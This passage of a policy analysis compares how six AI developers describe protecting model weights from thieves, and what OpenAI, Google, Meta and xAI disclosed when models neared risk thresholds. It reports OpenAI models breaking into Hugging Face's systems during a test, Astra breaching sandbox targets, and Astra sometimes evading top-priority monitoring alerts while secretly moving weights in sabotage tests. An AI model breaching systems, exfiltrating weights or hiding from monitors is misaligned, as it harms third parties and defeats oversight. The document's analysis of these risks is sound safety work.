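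Google's examples of measures for 2+ support the same conclusion. They include reviews of training data for signs of tampering, an item more likely to come from the Code than from RAND. The Code includes almost the same measure in its section on insiders, while RAND leaves tampering with training data out of its scale. Google also lists background checks, red-teaming and staff who respond to intruders, but these are too common to reveal much about its sources.

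The timing is less conclusive. The final Code appeared in July 2025, two months before version 3.0, so Google could have made the change in that version. It may have waited until enforcement was closer, or raised the level because its models had become more dangerous. If the Code were the only reason, it would be odd for Google to limit 2+ to models that reach a capability threshold. The Code's minimum list applies to every model the security commitment covers, although a signatory can phase in the measures.

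The match with SB 53 is even weaker. "Unauthorized modification" is a common phrase in computer security, and Google added it only to its reasons for the CBRN level, whereas the Californian clause covers the unreleased weights of all frontier models. SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. If Google relies on this framework to comply, and the new level counts as a material change, its change log is a rather thin justification, because it describes what 2+ should protect against but doesn't explain why Google now thinks that protection is necessary.

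### The other four companies

xAI's June 2026 framework contains the most distinctive match. It promises a documented "Security Goal", the Code's own term with the same capitals, and lists "insider threats" and "other foreseeable actors" where the Code has "other expected threat actors". A company that wasn't following the Code would be unlikely to choose all of this independently. xAI also added state-sponsored actors, which the Code doesn't name.

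California's SB 53 probably influenced xAI as well. The company retitled its policy from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" in a version dated December 30, 2025, just before the law took effect. The law's term for the required document is "frontier AI framework".

Meta hasn't signed the Code, so SB 53 is the more likely influence on its April 2026 rewrite. Meta now refers to "internal and external threat actors" and covers tampering as well as theft. It also promises to explain redactions as far as it safely can, which is close to what the Californian law requires. The three changes together are better evidence of the law's influence than the reference to internal and external actors alone. That reference is weak evidence because OpenAI wrote of "external and internal adversaries" in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53.

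In February 2025, before the Code was final, Microsoft promised to stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Microsoft and the Code's drafters probably both took these categories of attacker from RAND. In 2026, Microsoft added language about using RAND's levels as a benchmark for "unreleased model weights". This could be a response to the Code, which requires signatories to report how their security compares with guidance such as RAND's.

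Amazon has also signed the Code, but its public framework still dates from February 2025 and commits the company only to preventing "unauthorized access". Signing the Code has therefore not led every company to name attackers in public.

### What a compliant statement could look like

METR has published templates that developers can adapt. The earliest, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, draws mainly on the third draft of the EU Code and sets RAND's SL3 as the minimum security goal. The template's fictional developer must reach SL3 before it develops a model that crosses the threshold for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. For a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, it must reach "SL4+". One reason METR gives is that a top state attacker could steal the model and use it to speed up its own research.

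This rule is stricter than Google's framework in two respects. In 2025, when Google used a doubling of progress as its example, it recommended SL3 rather than SL4. The template also requires the security to be in place before the developer builds the model, whereas Google's current threshold refers to a model that "has been used" to accelerate research. METR acknowledged that nobody had yet developed SL4+ security measures, so a developer that adopted this rule might have to delay such a model for a long time.

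METR revised its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) after the EU published the final Code. The August version keeps SL3 as the goal for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. METR writes that security should prevent theft "by most malicious attackers", which fits SL3 because most attackers aren't states. It also notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these levels and that the example measures may not be sufficient. By November, METR had added California's requirements and a warning that it didn't consider the template state of the art, which the Code requires a framework to be.

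A developer could combine METR's approach with the Code's definitions in a few lines. It would state that its security can likely stop ten experienced criminals with several months and €1 million, as well as any insider who tries to steal the weights without help. It would also state whether it expects states to attack, and the capability threshold from which it aims to stop their ordinary operations. An auditor would then know what kind of attack to simulate. Among the six companies, Microsoft comes closest to making the first statement, but only for high-risk models. xAI names all the relevant groups but doesn't state their resources or how likely it is to stop them.

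## What developers disclosed when models crossed their thresholds

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it has placed a model at that level of its Preparedness Framework. When it released Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said it had encrypted the model's weights and tightened access to them, but it did not state a security level or name any outside attackers who might try to steal them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to a cyber threshold but did not cross it. Meta and xAI mainly described how their models behave.

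### Astra's path from warning to release

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It released the model 27 days later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | What it disclosed about protecting the weights | Thief named |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It can't rule out that Astra is Critical | Enhanced weight protections and encryption | None |
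| August 18 | It will rewrite its framework | Nothing about weights, but stronger isolation of research systems | None |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical | Nothing about weights | None |
| September 3 | Astra is released | Encryption and access controls, and measures to detect and limit theft | Insiders, through the name of a programme |

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite eleven days after its first warning about Astra, and released the model sixteen days after that with version 2 still in force. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework in time, and it may not have foreseen how quickly its models would improve. Because version 2 has no security standard for Critical models, readers had nothing to compare Astra's protection with.

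OpenAI had also promised to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. In August it took narrower steps, pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements and letting other work continue. It also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra, but restarted it on August 28, four days before rating Astra Critical.

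OpenAI could argue that it had specified the controls by then, since the framework doesn't require it to publish them. It could also argue that the promise never applied, because it formally rated Astra Critical only once it believed the safeguards were sufficient. That reading would make the promise nearly meaningless, since a company could always delay the rating until its safeguards were ready. Version 2 also requires extra safeguards as soon as OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, so a late rating shouldn't delay them.

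Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped the promise in February.

### Two routes to harm

In its September 1 post, OpenAI says it has to cover two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious people using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI does not list theft of Astra's weights as a pathway.

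OpenAI's described measures for the first pathway are refusals, filters, closer monitoring of risky accounts and limited access to the most advanced functions. That pathway could be read to include a thief who runs a stolen copy, since he is also a malicious user. Only the refusals would remain in a stolen copy, and he could train them away.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, indicates how much the safeguards limit the model's help to attackers. Security professionals can apply for Daybreak Blue, a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI vets the applicants and continues to monitor those it accepts. On a set of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completed 2.4 percent with the ordinary safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. Someone who stole the model and removed its safeguards would presumably get at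 least as much help, without vetting or monitoring.

Good safeguards on the public service also make theft a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 2 percent through misuse of the service, 1 percent through the model's own actions and 1 percent through theft. Theft is then about a quarter of the total risk. If OpenAI cuts the first two risks by four fifths, to 0.4 and 0.2 percent, the total falls to about 1.6 percent and theft's share rises to more than 60 percent. The actual share could be higher, because people whom the service refuses would have more reason to steal the model.

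OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is hard to establish without estimating how likely theft is. The company may have made that estimate internally. Under version 2, it prepares an internal report that lists the ways a deployment could cause severe harm and matches each with safeguards and security controls. The system card contains only a public summary of the report. OpenAI removed details that might help attackers, but mentioning theft would not have helped them.

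### The actors in Astra's system card

OpenAI mentions many kinds of dangerous actor in the card, but almost all of them are people who might misuse Astra through its service.

| Actor | Where OpenAI mentions it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lone wolves, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents | Biological and chemical threats | Misusers |
| Well-resourced actors and smaller operations | Cyber threats | Misusers |
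| People using compromised accounts of trusted customers | Cyber threats | Misusers who steal access to the service, not the weights |
| High-risk entities, and users in high-risk jurisdictions | Access for security professionals | Customers whose access OpenAI restricts |
| Insiders | The name of its "Insider Risk" programme | Possible thieves |
| Astra itself | Tests of its monitoring | A model that might move weights |

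The only human thieves that OpenAI singles out are therefore insiders, as in its two frameworks. OpenAI also has a Threat Intelligence programme, which presumably studies outside attackers, but it doesn't describe those attackers. The card's biological section mentions states, but the concern there is what a government's weapons programme might do with the model's help, not theft of the model by a state.

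The card's passage on security controls is only two paragraphs long. OpenAI says it uses access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, along with "dedicated detections and controls to mitigate model-weight exfiltration". Elsewhere in the card, it says it has used encryption and "enhanced access controls" to better secure Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights that it saves during training.

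These are sensible measures, but OpenAI's list for High models already includes encryption, access management and monitoring, so the difference between High and Critical is mostly in words such as "enhanced" and "increased". OpenAI may have encrypted only some checkpoints before and now encrypt all of them, or it may now let far fewer people open them, and either change would be a real improvement.

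To measure Astra's biological abilities, OpenAI made a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals, and let SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, test one. The weights of that version need more protection than those of the released model, because a thief wouldn't have to remove the refusals. OpenAI presumably extends its extra protection for Astra's checkpoints to this version, but doesn't say so.

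### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In a briefing on August 18, OpenAI said that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident but that it had underscored the urgency, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's own posts suggest a closer connection. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks after the incident to harden its infrastructure.

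Until then, a reader of the Preparedness Framework would have thought security mainly meant keeping people away from the weights. After the incident, OpenAI had the more immediate problem of keeping a model inside the company's systems and out of everyone else's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests.

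Some of the new measures would also work against thieves. In August, OpenAI said it was reducing "standing privileges", permissions that stay active when nobody needs them, and removing shared services that might be vulnerable. These changes would make it harder for the organised criminal group in the earlier example to widen its access.

OpenAI's monitoring is more specialised, with automated systems that examine a model's reasoning and tool use for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This could catch a thief who asked an internal copy of Astra for help. But an engineer who copied the weights with an ordinary command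 would leave no model reasoning to examine, so OpenAI would have to catch him by other means, such as its Insider Risk programme.

OpenAI had good reasons to focus on containment. Its models had just broken into another company, and it has reported no theft of its weights. Models also start inside the network and work much faster than people. But outside thieves use methods that containment doesn't address, such as bribing an employee or compromising a supplier. They may also leave no sign, so a lack of known thefts is weaker evidence that none happened than a lack of known break-ins by models would be.

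### Tests of OpenAI's defences

The closest thing to a public test of OpenAI's security is Sandbox Bench, which OpenAI describes in the system card. Its 22 isolated targets are modelled on kinds of software that OpenAI uses internally. They include programs that run code, programs that read files, and gateways that control which traffic can leave a network. Astra broke 10 targets, including one of the three gateways. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one target. All but one of the flaws in the targets were previously unknown.

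OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this software alone, because other layers surround it, including hardened virtual machines. That is a reasonable defence, but layers quickly become less protective as an attacker gets better at breaking each one. If a system had four independent layers, each as easy to break as the average target in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of getting through all four would be (1/22)⁴, or about 1 in 234,000. Astra's would be (10/22)⁴, or about 1 in 23. OpenAI's outer layers are probably much stronger than these targets, so both models' real chances should be far lower. But Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened operating system within 12 hours, which suggests it could threaten more than the first layer.

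A human thief could benefit from the same abilities. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lists the company's own infrastructure among the systems that people might hack with a model at the Critical cyber level. With an unrestricted copy of Astra, a lone hacker might match a criminal group, so OpenAI now has a reason to plan for stronger thieves than before the release. Such a hacker would still face limits. In tests for OpenAI, the security company Irregular saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

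OpenAI also tested whether its monitoring would detect sabotage by Astra. It told the model to do ordinary coding work in a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems while secretly carrying out a second task, such as transferring protected weights. A monitor designed for the test, which had access to both the model's reasoning and its actions, caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's regular monitoring was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team. OpenAI's results combine all the sabotage tasks, so they don't show how often the model moved weights without setting off that alert. Because the model was following instructions, the test measured its ability to hide a theft, not its inclination to commit one.

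OpenAI let several outside organisations test Astra, but none of the tests in the card was an attempt to steal the weights.

| Outside tester | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking ability |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and refusals |
| UK AI Security Institute | Behaviour in simulated hacking and research tasks, and traits that could help it evade monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage |
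| Four private red-teaming organisations | Ways to get around the safeguards |

These organisations learned a lot about what Astra can do and how it behaves, but a company can pass all of these tests even if its weights are poorly protected. Cathedral's search for weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, announced in November, comes closer to testing that protection.

### Gemini and the alert threshold

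Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive that tracks changes to companies' policies. Google ties its recommended security levels to the Critical Capability Levels, so reaching the alert threshold didn't trigger a recommendation. If the model had reached the Critical Capability Level, Google would have recommended SL2 under version 3.0 of its framework and 2+ under version 3.1.

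An alert is meant to give Google time to prepare, so it is also a good moment to disclose how well the weights are protected. Without a stated level, readers can't tell whether Google's security was already at 2+ or still at SL2. If it was at 2+, the next model could cross the threshold without delay. Otherwise, Google would first need better defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals, or a reason to accept the lower level.

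Google's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro is below the cyber threshold itself helps in judging how dangerous theft of the model would be. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report*, on an earlier model, defines Critical Capability Levels as abilities that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A stolen copy would have almost no such measures. If Google is right, a thief would gain less from Gemini 3.1 Pro than from a model like Astra. This conclusion is weaker if the thief can improve the model with further training, or if Google's tests missed some of its abilities.

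### Muse Spark and Grok 4.20

Meta announced a Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark, the closed model it introduced in April 2026, and summarised the findings. Meta tested the model with and without protections against thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses, and found "strong safeguards" in every category it measured. It also concluded that the model lacked the autonomy to pose a serious risk of escaping control.

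Of these two findings, only the one about autonomy would still hold if the model were stolen. A stolen copy has the same abilities as the original, although a thief could try to extend them. Meta's results without protections are therefore the relevant ones for judging how dangerous a stolen copy would be.

In the announcement, Meta doesn't mention theft of the weights or give a security level, but it says its preparedness reports will cover risk assessments, test results, the reasons for its decisions and remaining limitations. Its framework adds to that list an overview of how Meta secures the weights, which would be the natural place to name the attackers it plans for.

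Muse Wonder Full is a better test of Meta's promises, because Meta could not rule out that the model would be high risk without its safeguards. If Meta's current framework keeps version 2's security rules for high-risk models, Meta should have applied the heightened controls or explained why an uncertain rating didn't require them.

xAI described its testing of Grok 4.20 in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published the day before Meta's announcement. It measured the model's behaviour in two areas, malicious use and loss of control, and assessed its abilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. As with Muse Spark, the measurements of ability say more about a stolen copy than the measurements of behaviour do.

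xAI still relied on its standing claim about "a motivated non-state actor", so even a very dangerous result would not have triggered a new promise about theft. That claim mattered more as Grok became more capable, because better models attract better-resourced thieves. xAI could have reported in each new system card whether it had tested the claim again. It withdrew the claim less than three months after publishing the Grok 4.20 card.
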